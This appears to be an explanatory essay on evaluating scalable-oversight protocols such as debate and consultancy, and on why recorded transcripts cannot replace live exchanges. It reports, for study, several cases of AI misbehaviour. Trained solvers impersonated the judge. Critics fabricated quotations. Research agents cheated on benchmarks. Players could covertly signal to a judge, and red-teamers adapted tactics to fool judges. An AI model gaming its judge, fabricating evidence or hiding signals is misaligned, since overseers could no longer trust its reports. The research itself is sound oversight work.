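# Why static benchmarks cannot evaluate interactive oversight protocols, and what could replace them

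## Oversight by interaction, and what a test of it has to show

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can check and correct AI systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Several of its proposals are oversight protocols, which are sets of rules for a conversation in which a weaker judge checks the work of one or more stronger AI systems. The judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, reads the conversation or takes part in it before giving a verdict. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Cross-examination adds questions that depend on the answers already given. In adaptive red-teaming, attackers study the system under test and adjust their attempts in response to it.

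Researchers usually measure AI systems with static benchmarks, tests that fix in advance both the inputs and the material the judge sees. This works less well for conversations than for exams, because in a conversation each side responds to the other.

### Why a weaker overseer needs help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. It began by dividing tasks into three levels of difficulty. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as sorting pictures. The next are tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In the hardest, a person cannot tell whether the result is right, because the behaviour is too complicated or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need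 criticising in turn.

The board game Go shows why this regress need not be hopeless. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But the novice can watch a second copy of the program reply, then the first copy answer, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score.

Current training methods make this a practical problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the raters cannot tell true answers from ones that merely sound true, training rewards sounding true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Replacing the human raters with a model does not remove the difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider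 it natural for developers to have each generation of model judge the training of the next, an arrangement in which the judge is routinely weaker than the model it judges.

### Four protocols on one question

Michael and colleagues ran their experiments on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One story, "The Cool War", follows a Soviet spy called Pashkov, and the question is why he sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The experimenters use the answer key, which gives A, as the ground truth and withhold it from the judge. Human debaters who had read the story stood in for stronger AI systems. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge, in place of debaters who think better, until AI systems clearly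 surpass people.

In debate, as proposed in 2018, two players see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Most experiments since then, including this one, assign the two players opposite answers.

In the Pashkov debate, the judge began at 50/50. The debater for A quoted a report that two Cuban agents were under arrest, and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. The debater for B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% for B and asked A's debater to explain. Two rounds later, that debater produced the decisive passage, which shows that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car after the sale.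 B's debater did not contest it, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, both players at a Nash equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing strategy alone) should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The claim is empirical and may hold for some subjects but not others.

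There is also a mathematical argument that a short debate could settle a very large question. Suppose we replace the human judge with any polynomial-time algorithm *H*, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*, so it can decide only problems in the complexity class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If one player supplies evidence *x*, the judge can decide whether ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which is the class NP. If an opponent can then object with *y*, the question becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), or whether some case survives every objection. With polynomially many turns, optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

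Counting primes shows the mechanism. One player claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number and gives counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent names the bad half. The first player then gives counts for its two halves, and the halving continues until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes about *n* steps for a range of 2ⁿ numbers. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who gets the last step right, so Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. In their one small experiment, an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them.

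**Consultancy.** The judge has one expert, the consultant, and no opponent to correct the consultant's claims. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer with equal probability and doubled the length limits, so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. On the Pashkov question, the consultant was assigned B. The judge was suspicious throughout and at one point asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the arrests, called the argument a tough sell, and moved on. The judge learned in passing that Pashkov had pocketed an invoice, but never learned where he left it. After eleven speeches, the judge settled on B with 60% confidence and remarked, correctly, that evidence might be missing.

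The experimenters hand-picked this pair of sessions, so it shows how the two protocols run, but not how often either succeeds. Consultancy matters beyond its comparison with debate because it is close to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a single model because a user typically reviews one model's answer. But nobody assigns a chatbot the wrong answer half the time, as experimenters do with a consultant, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself.

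**Cross-examination.** Both sessions already included some cross-examination. The debate judge asked whether the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov, a question nobody could have written before the debater used the phrase. In other designs, the players question each other. A's debater might ask B's debater early on what Pashkov did with the invoice. B's debater would contradict the story by answering that he kept it, or concede the point by answering that he left it in the car. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal version in which one player reports a long computation step by step and the cross-examiner can accept or dispute each step. The judge checks only the disputed step, and whoever is right about it wins.

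**Adaptive red-teaming.** To test whether the consultancy rules protect the judge, a team repeatedly plays the consultant for answer B, with a new judge each time. If repeating a suggestive line seems to work, the team tries it earlier in the next session. If a judge blocks that by insisting on verified quotations, the team gives the next judge many verified quotations that are irrelevant to the question. The result is a list of the attacks that worked and some idea of how much effort each took, rather than the verdict on Pashkov that the other protocols produce.

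### Fixed questions and fixed transcripts

The Pashkov question comes from QuALITY, an existing dataset of reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues used it as a task bank, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which experimenters run new exchanges in each study, so the arguments differ between studies. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues did the same with nine datasets, taking 128 questions from each and making about five million model calls for the experiments.

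A set of transcripts differs from live interaction, though it may cover the same questions. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies. A static benchmark made from them would show a new judge what the debaters and consultants wrote for another judge in 2023. The new judge might weigh those words better than the original judge did, but could not ask further questions. In the Pashkov consultancy, for example, a new judge who wanted to know what happened to the invoice could not get an answer.

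A transcript leaves out a player's policy, which is the probability of each output the player could give in each situation. Holland and colleagues call this a strategy and define it as a probability distribution over messages for every history a player might face. A completed exchange is one random draw from the distribution that all the players' strategies, including the judge's, produce together.

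### Two uses for a verdict

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of an oversight protocol. It can work as a check at the moment of use, when AI systems argue about someone's question and help a judge reach a better verdict than the judge would have reached alone. It can also supply the reward in training, so that the model earns the most reward by being honest.

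Debate was first proposed as a training method. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can simply state its answer without holding a debate. Kenton and colleagues used debate for training in their 2026 experiments. A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the same model criticises the solution in a second role, and a weaker judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

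A protocol that is good enough for advice may not be good enough for training, which requires a much more reliable judge. A wrong verdict on a single question affects only that question, but when the same mistake is rewarded thousands of times, training will reinforce whatever triggers it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a player's outputs have been selected or trained to win the verdict, and judge hacking is winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that learning through debate can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy when the judge is not fully reliable.

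### Three claims a test may have to support

The most modest claim is that verdicts become more accurate. Judges who hear a debate about Pashkov should choose A more often than judges who hear a consultant or who guess. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy, which supports the claim for the judges and players in their study.

A stronger claim is that an honest player does better than a dishonest one. Testing it means running the protocol with a player who argues for A and again with a player who argues for B, then comparing how well each does with the judge. Accurate verdicts alone do not establish this claim. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The model they tried chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a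 sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust's verdicts would be highly accurate. But the protocol provides no oversight, and a liar would do exactly as well as an honest player.

The third claim is that a model trained on the verdicts becomes more accurate and stays so. The gain may not last, because reward and accuracy can diverge. Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key out of debate training and used it only for measurement. When they trained a single player with no critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and could not know when to stop. Evidence for the first two claims makes this one more plausible but cannot establish it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, addresses whether debate gives a weaker judge a better reward label than consultancy or the bare answer does.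 That is worth checking before a training run, but it does not show whether a model trained on those labels becomes more accurate and stays so.

Some harms fall outside all three claims. A debater can win honestly while choosing which true things to mention and how to frame them. Holland and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, a player can use this freedom to pass the judge a little information unrelated to the question in each round and still win. The proof doesn't establish whether trained language models would do this, but a test that records only verdicts would miss it if they did.

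### Three kinds of validity

A validity threat is a reason a test result may not mean what people take it to mean. The usual classification has three categories, and all of them apply to the story experiment.

An experiment has internal validity to the degree that the difference it reports was caused only by what the experimenters varied. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed their consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Practice could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy, and the researchers added partial controls to check for this.

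External validity is how far a result holds beyond the people, models, tasks and conditions in the test. The experts on Pashkov had read a story that the judge had not. An AI system that reasons better than its judge about evidence they can both see poses a different problem, and Michael and colleagues say they do not know whether their result applies there. Their judges also had no strong opinion on each question beforehand, whereas people judging a political dispute usually would.

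Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it stands for. OpenTrust lacks it because its high accuracy reflects the model's existing honesty, not the quality of the oversight. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) proposes a requirement for benchmarks of AI agents that also suits tests of oversight, which is that the ability under test must be necessary for earning the score. In the Pashkov experiment, that means the judge should need the exchange to find the answer. Human judges almost always did, because they had never seen the story. A language model acting as judge might have been trained on "The Cool War", which is in the public domain, and could then answer correctly without using anything the debaters said.

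## Why recorded transcripts cannot stand in for live interaction

An oversight protocol's accuracy depends on the judge and the players, so a set of transcripts measures it only for the people or models who took part. An evaluator usually wants to know how accurate the protocol would be with AI systems trained to win under it, which may not exist yet.

### What a set of transcripts estimates

Write *R* for the rules of the protocol, *J* for the judge and *π* for the players' policies. A question *q* comes from the task bank, and the exchange produces a transcript *τ*, a sequence of messages *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on that ends with the judge's verdict. The probability of the whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given the question and everything said before it:

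P(*τ* | *q*, *R*, *J*, *π*) = ∏ₜ p(*m*ₜ | *q*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁)

On a player's turn, p comes from that player's policy. On the judge's turn, it comes from the judge. The rules settle whose turn it is and which messages are legal. A score *s*(*q*, *τ*) then rates the outcome, for instance 1 if the verdict matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't. The value of the protocol is the expected score over questions and transcripts:

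V(*R*, *J*, *π*) = E[*s*(*q*, *τ*)]

The average score of recorded exchanges between players with policies *π*₀ before a judge *J*₀, under rules *R*, estimates V(*R*, *J*₀, *π*₀). An evaluator who plans to train AI systems on the verdicts of judge *J* needs V(*R*, *J*, *π*\*), where *π*\* denotes the policies this training would produce. Those policies depend on *R* and *J*, because players learn whatever wins under those rules with that judge. Collecting more transcripts from the old players reduces the sampling error in the estimate of the first quantity, but not the difference between the two quantities.

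The story experiment shows how much the players matter. Michael and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with human players, most of them from a university debate team, and again with GPT-4 in their place. With human players, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, not a detectable difference. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Someone who had only the GPT-4 transcripts would have concluded that an opponent adds nothing and that dishonest consultants are easy to catch. The samples are small (76 consultancies with GPT-4 and 96 with people), but a plausible explanation is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest.

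The human transcripts may mislead in the same way. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, in which case some of the 84% accuracy came from the dishonest debaters' mistakes. Rereading the debates won't settle this, because a reader would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have found an answer.

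Importance weighting is a standard way to correct for data from the wrong distribution. It multiplies each recorded score by the transcript's probability under the new policies, *π*\*, divided by its probability under the old ones, *π*₀. The evaluator can't compute this ratio before training because *π*\* isn't available yet, and if people wrote the transcripts, *π*₀ is unknown too. Even if both were known, the method could only reweight recorded messages, so it couldn't evaluate messages that appear only under the new policies.

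Training can make a rare message common. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic in 2026, it learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or the missing critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. If the untrained model did this in, say, one of every 10,000 outputs, a dataset of 413 transcripts (the number Michael and colleagues collected) would have about a 4% chance of containing an example.

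### Where replay breaks down

A recorded opponent cannot respond to new arguments. Suppose an evaluator assigns a new debater to argue for answer B in the Pashkov debate and replays the old speeches for A. Those speeches rebut quotations that the previous debater chose. If the new debater makes a different case, it goes unanswered, and the judge may take the silence as a concession. That inference is reasonable in a live debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters can get by with less quoted evidence than consultants because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. In a replay, the lack of a rebuttal is not evidence for the claim, because the opponent never heard it.

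*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as interactive only if what a system encounters next depends partly on what it did before, and if that dependence matters for the evaluation. A scripted dialogue fails this condition because its later prompts are already written, and adding more recorded turns doesn't change that.

An opponent that responds but cannot learn may also be too weak. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with critics whose weights were frozen, and the results were similar to those with no critic, or worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. However, they give few details of these runs, and they also cite a best-of-N study in which optimising the critic added little, so it is still unclear whether the critic has to train.

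**A transcript can't answer a question that nobody asked when it was recorded.** Cross-examination is the clearest case. In feedback sessions, the judges in the story experiment worked out tactics for questioning a consultant they didn't trust. One was to make the best case they could for the opposite answer and have the consultant disprove it. Another was to request more of the text around a quotation, by line number, and then ask the consultant to explain it. A consultant's recorded answers to another judge don't address these questions.

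The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If a judge has 20 sensible questions to choose from in each of three rounds, there are 8,000 possible sequences of questions, and a transcript contains one of them. The other branches have no recorded answers, so importance weighting has no data to reweight for them. A model could write the missing answers, but the evaluator would then be running a new exchange with a new player. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise concludes that a formal guarantee has to hold after every possible dialogue history, because a model's answers can steer which questions come next.

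**Changing a rule changes what debaters have reason to say.** In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates between language models on the same kind of story questions. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Judges became less accurate when quotations were removed, because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. An evaluator can't reproduce that experiment by deleting the quotations from old transcripts, because the debaters in those transcripts expected a check on their claims.

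Cutting a transcript short has a similar flaw. In the story experiment, the judge could always ask for another round. Michael and colleagues think this discouraged lying, because an opponent might still expose the lie. The first two rounds of such a debate therefore differ from a debate that both players know will end after two.

Length limits also affect what the players write. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic's grew longer and longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Under a limit, the critic mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. So the choice of judge affects what the players write as well as how well it is evaluated.

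Developers can train on a published set. Khan and colleagues openly fine-tuned a judge on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had released. That is a reasonable use of the data, but those debates can no longer test that judge. Training can also contaminate a test without including any of its items. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports research in which training data that only described the design of evaluations led models to score safer on benchmarks. New questions help against memorised answers, but they don't hide the format of the test.

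### One argument per question

The error can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each dishonest argument has an independent 5% chance of fooling the judge. On a dataset with one dishonest argument per question, the judge would appear 95% robust. But an adversary could use best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs from a model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The adversary then succeeds if at least one of the N arguments would fool the judge, which has probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. For the same judge, that probability is 40% with 10 arguments and 92% with 50.

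This example depends heavily on the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Real judges probably find some questions harder than others, so repeated attempts would help the adversary less. The table compares three invented judges. A single dishonest argument fools each of them 5% of the time on average.

| How the 5% arises | One argument | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
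| Every argument has a 5% chance on every question | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Each argument has a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Every argument works on 5% of the questions and none works on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three judges would get the same score on a dataset with one recorded argument per question. With several arguments per question, differences between the judges would start to show, but only on the kinds of arguments the recorded player tends to write.

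The example also leaves out the honest side of a debate, which can select its arguments too. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. So an evaluator with transcripts from weak players can't even assume that optimisation will make the protocol worse.

### If extra turns and questions make little difference

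Several experiments have found that interaction adds little. If four-turn debates work no better than two-turn debates, and judges who ask questions are no more accurate than judges who only read, then it may seem that we could learn as much from transcripts as from live exchanges, with less effort.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the agent score difference, which is how much better an AI system scores under a protocol when it argues for the true answer than for the false one. Out of a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 whether it had two turns or four, and whether the players spoke in turn or at the same time. But the problems came from school mathematics, and the judge scored 1.24 without help, so extra turns could add little. The researchers warn that the simplicity of the problems may explain the result, since in theory more turns of debate should help only on harder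 ones. They used 100 questions and a single judge model.

In the same experiment, letting the judge ask questions had a large effect. A single argument without questions scored 1.23, while consultancy, which adds the judge's questions, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers suggest that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. If that is right, an estimate of consultancy's safety based on one-off arguments would have been badly wrong.

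Khan and colleagues made the most direct comparison for debate. In their static version, human judges read a finished debate and gave a verdict. In the interactive version, judges could comment or ask questions after each round. To the researchers' surprise, accuracy was identical. When they reviewed the debates that judges got wrong, they found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, while a judge's unanswered concern played a part in only 5%. Questions could do little about poor quotations, which probably explains why interaction did not improve accuracy.

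Model judges did worse with interaction than without it. Extra rounds of debate didn't help them either, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost accuracy after the second round. But in consultancy, more rounds of questioning improved accuracy, and dishonest consultants became less persuasive. The school mathematics problems suggest the opposite. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they rule out a general assumption that questioning is harmless or useful.

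"Static" in this comparison describes the judge's role, not the debaters', who wrote new arguments for this protocol and could answer each other from the second round. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator may not need a judge who speaks. It didn't test whether old transcripts predict what differently trained debaters would do, so evaluators may still need new exchanges.

By contrast, Michael and colleagues report weaker evidence that judges' questions help. In a pilot, they tried debates without judge questions and found that judges stayed confused about basic points. Debaters either repeated themselves or stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case already was. The researchers were their own participants, and they give no accuracy figures.

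Whether another turn helps may also depend on the judge. With their standard judge, Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage in letting the solver rebut the critique. When they weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the rebuttal helped keep verdicts reliable as training went on and improved the solver's accuracy. With a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge without one. An evaluator who had tested only the standard judge would have dropped the rebuttal and missed its benefit for a weaker judge.

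The player's ability also matters, at least in a related setting. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on situation puzzles, which they solve by asking questions and using the judge's sparse feedback. Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4% of the puzzles with five rounds and 30.4% with twenty, while DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 4.3% and 15.2%. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because the puzzles involve no deception and the model asks the questions, but it suggests that a finding about turn counts may not hold as models improve.

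The main problem with recordings isn't caused by the number of turns, so none of these results addresses it. In the invented example above, the recorded score is wrong even though the adversary makes a single argument and the judge asks nothing. Evaluators can reasonably cut turns that don't help, but they still need players who have had the chance to adapt.

### Safety benchmarks that predicted behaviour in conversation

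*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It describes AI agents that search for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of a language model. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, spends about half an hour training a small model with it, receives a score on three to five public safety benchmarks, and tries again. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. The experiments covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

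The researchers then tested the newly trained models with Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in open-ended adversarial conversations. The agents had not optimised for Petri, and the researchers had not used it to choose among methods. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the new models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure. Petri scores also improved as benchmark scores rose. The best methods had beaten the baseline on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

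This is good evidence that fixed tests can predict behaviour in live conversation, and it rules out the claim that they never do. But the benchmarks fixed only the prompts, and the model wrote new answers each time. In the terms used here, they were closer to task banks than to sets of recorded exchanges, such as old debates, where the answers are fixed too.

The optimisation target also differed from that in debate training, where the players optimise against the judge whose reliability is in question. The agents optimised benchmark scores, and Petri then examined models that had never trained against it. A comparable experiment would train the model to get good marks from Petri's grader and then check independently whether its behaviour had improved.

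Chen and colleagues also took precautions that a published set of transcripts lacks. The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise, so using several mattered. Even so, the researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in ten they built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.

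Good benchmark scores also sometimes predicted audit results poorly. When the researchers required some agents to propose more novel methods, the winning methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. When the researchers moved to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, they had the agent optimise Petri scores directly instead of the public benchmarks, because people already use such models as agents whose behaviour can do harm. They don't claim their main result extends to oversight, which they list among the tasks too hard to supervise for this approach.

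### What recorded exchanges are good for

Xuan and colleagues recommend adding interactive tests where interaction is part of the ability being measured, and keeping fixed tests elsewhere because they are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare. Recorded material suits several tasks in evaluating an oversight protocol.

Recorded transcripts are still useful for screening judges. Khan and colleagues gave identical debates to several judge models, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to the judges. They also swapped the order of the two answers and found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. A judge that fails on arguments from untrained players is unlikely to cope with trained ones, so an evaluator can use recordings to rule out a judge with little effort, but not to approve one. The evaluator should also remove the original judge's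 comments before reusing a transcript. When Khan and colleagues prepared the human debates for fine-tuning, they deleted the judge's last message because it often said which answer looked better.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo to predict only the correct answer made it a better judge, but fine-tuning it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

Recorded work can also test whether a critic can spot errors. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic on a fixed set of solutions with known answers, and it learned to tell right from wrong accurately. They then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth about the same solutions, and progress was slow. The fixed set alone could not have revealed this difficulty, because measuring it required the judge's reactions.

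Old transcripts are also useful for checking the answer key. After each session in the story experiment, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it fully ambiguous in 10% of cases and wrong or probably wrong in 3%. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. Human debate, at 84% accuracy, therefore fell 8.5 points short of the estimated maximum, which is about half its 16-point gap from a perfect score.

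Finally, a recording can supply the opening of a new exchange. The May and June newsletter reports that replaying real production conversations, along with simulating deployments, gives more accurate measurements of misbehaviour. An evaluator of debate could start from the second round of an old transcript and have new players continue on both sides. The old speeches would give them a realistic position to argue from, and they could respond to whatever came next.

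## Choosing the score and the baseline

After running new exchanges, an evaluator has to choose how to score them and which baseline to compare the score with, and both choices affect the conclusion. An evaluator who counts correct verdicts can judge a set of debates a success, even though the same debates would look like a failure if the evaluator asked how well a liar would have done.

### Judge accuracy

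Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. When the judge accepts or rejects one proposed answer at a time, there are four possible outcomes. TP counts the right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers that the judge rejects, FP the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN the right answers that the judge rejects:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

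This score supports the claim that one protocol produces more accurate verdicts than another for the players and judge tested, but little more. OpenTrust, the hypothetical protocol in which the judge believes whatever answer the AI system picks, shows why. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues expect OpenTrust to beat any real oversight protocol on this score when the model is mostly truthful, because a weak judge who tried to check the model's answers would sometimes reject a right one. But if a model that preferred to lie replaced the truthful one, accuracy would fall to zero, even though the rules and judge stayed the same.

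A correct verdict also doesn't rule out other harm done through the transcript, which Holland and colleagues argue evaluators should examine separately.

### Agent score difference

The agent score difference measures whether honesty pays. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer when a player argues for it, and *f* the probability that the judge gives the false answer when, in a separate run, the player argues for that instead:

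agent score difference = log *t* − log *f*

If the judge believes an honest player with probability 0.8 and a liar with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0, as it should be for a protocol that gives a player no reason to be honest.

Because *t* and *f* come from different runs, they need not add up to 1. They do when two copies of one model debate each other and speak simultaneously. The copy always argues for the answer the player is not defending, and neither can reply to the other within a round, so the judge reads the same arguments in both runs. Then *f* = 1 − *t*, and the agent score difference becomes log *t* − log(1 − *t*), the log-odds that the judge gives the right answer. In this case alone, the difference also measures the judge's own score.

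In a sequential debate, the last speaker may have an advantage, so switching sides changes the transcript. In a debate between different models, switching moves the better debater to the other side. In consultancy, the judge hears an argument for only one side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore object to earlier experiments that compared debate with consultancy by judge accuracy, because accuracy reflects the incentive to be honest in simultaneous debate but not in consultancy.

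The logarithms become infinite when the judge assigns an answer zero probability. For their own results, the researchers used a version based on Brier scores, which are squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*), which is 0.4 for the example above.

A positive difference means that an honest player scores higher than a liar, but the verdicts may still be poor. A judge who believes an honest player with probability 0.4 and a liar with probability 0.3 also produces a logarithmic difference of 0.29, despite usually disbelieving the honest player. An average can also hide exceptions. Suppose that on every question the judge believes an honest player with probability 0.9 and a liar with probability 0.2, which gives a Brier-based score of 1.40. If those probabilities were reversed on one question in a hundred, the average would fall only to 1.37, but a player who could recognise such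 questions would know when to lie. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases.

The liar in these tests is also a model told to argue for the wrong answer. If it argues badly, as GPT-4 seems to have done as a consultant in the story experiment, the protocol appears to reward honesty more than it would against a capable liar.

In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' small experiment on school mathematics, the judge was GPT-4o mini. The players were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer for each problem. The judge's unaided score was 1.24, which works out to an average probability of 81% for the right answer. Simultaneous debate with four turns produced the best debate score, 1.42, or about 86%, which is a modest improvement.

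On the same formula, consultancy's much lower scores mean that an honest consultant gained only 14 to 18 percentage points more belief than a lying one. A developer would have created a stronger incentive for honesty by having the judge ignore the consultant and reward agreement with the judge's own opinion. But that reward can only teach a model to repeat what the judge already believes.

### Telling right solutions from wrong ones

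In some debate designs, a proposer offers one solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether it is right. The judge's accuracy depends on how many of the solutions are right. Suppose 70 out of 100 are. A judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. A judge who accepts 60 right and 20 wrong solutions, and rejects 10 right and 10 wrong ones, is also 70% accurate but has some ability to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

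The Matthews correlation coefficient separates these two judges:

coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdict gives no information about whether the solution is right. For the more discerning judge, the coefficient is (600 − 200) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), or about 0.22. For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

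An alternative is macro-F1, which averages two scores, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for right solutions and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 because accuracy would reward judges who default to one verdict, and because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer.

| Score | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who accepts 60 right and 20 wrong |
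|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0.22 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

These scores matter less for debates between two assigned answers. If the experimenters shuffle the order of the answers, a judge who always picks the first one is right only half the time.

Both scores support the claim that a judge can discriminate between the solutions in the test. Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews coefficient during their 2026 training runs and treated a fall as the sign of judge hacking. But the coefficient can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. Suppose the judge with a coefficient of 0.22 still accepts six-sevenths of right solutions and two-thirds of wrong ones, while the proposer improves until 95% of its solutions are right. The coefficient drops to about 0.12. If the proposer improved only from 65% to 75%, the coefficient would barely change. An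 evaluator can check for this effect by separately reporting how often the judge rejects right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones.

The error rates also matter because the two kinds of error have different effects in training. Accepting a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved macro-F1 in three of five pairings of a stronger player with a weaker judge. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. A single summary score would not have shown that almost all of the improvement was in the more harmful kind of error.

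### What the trained model gets right

To support the claim that training on the verdicts makes a model more accurate, an evaluator needs to measure proposer accuracy, the fraction of questions the proposer answers correctly. This score is calculated without using the judge's opinion.

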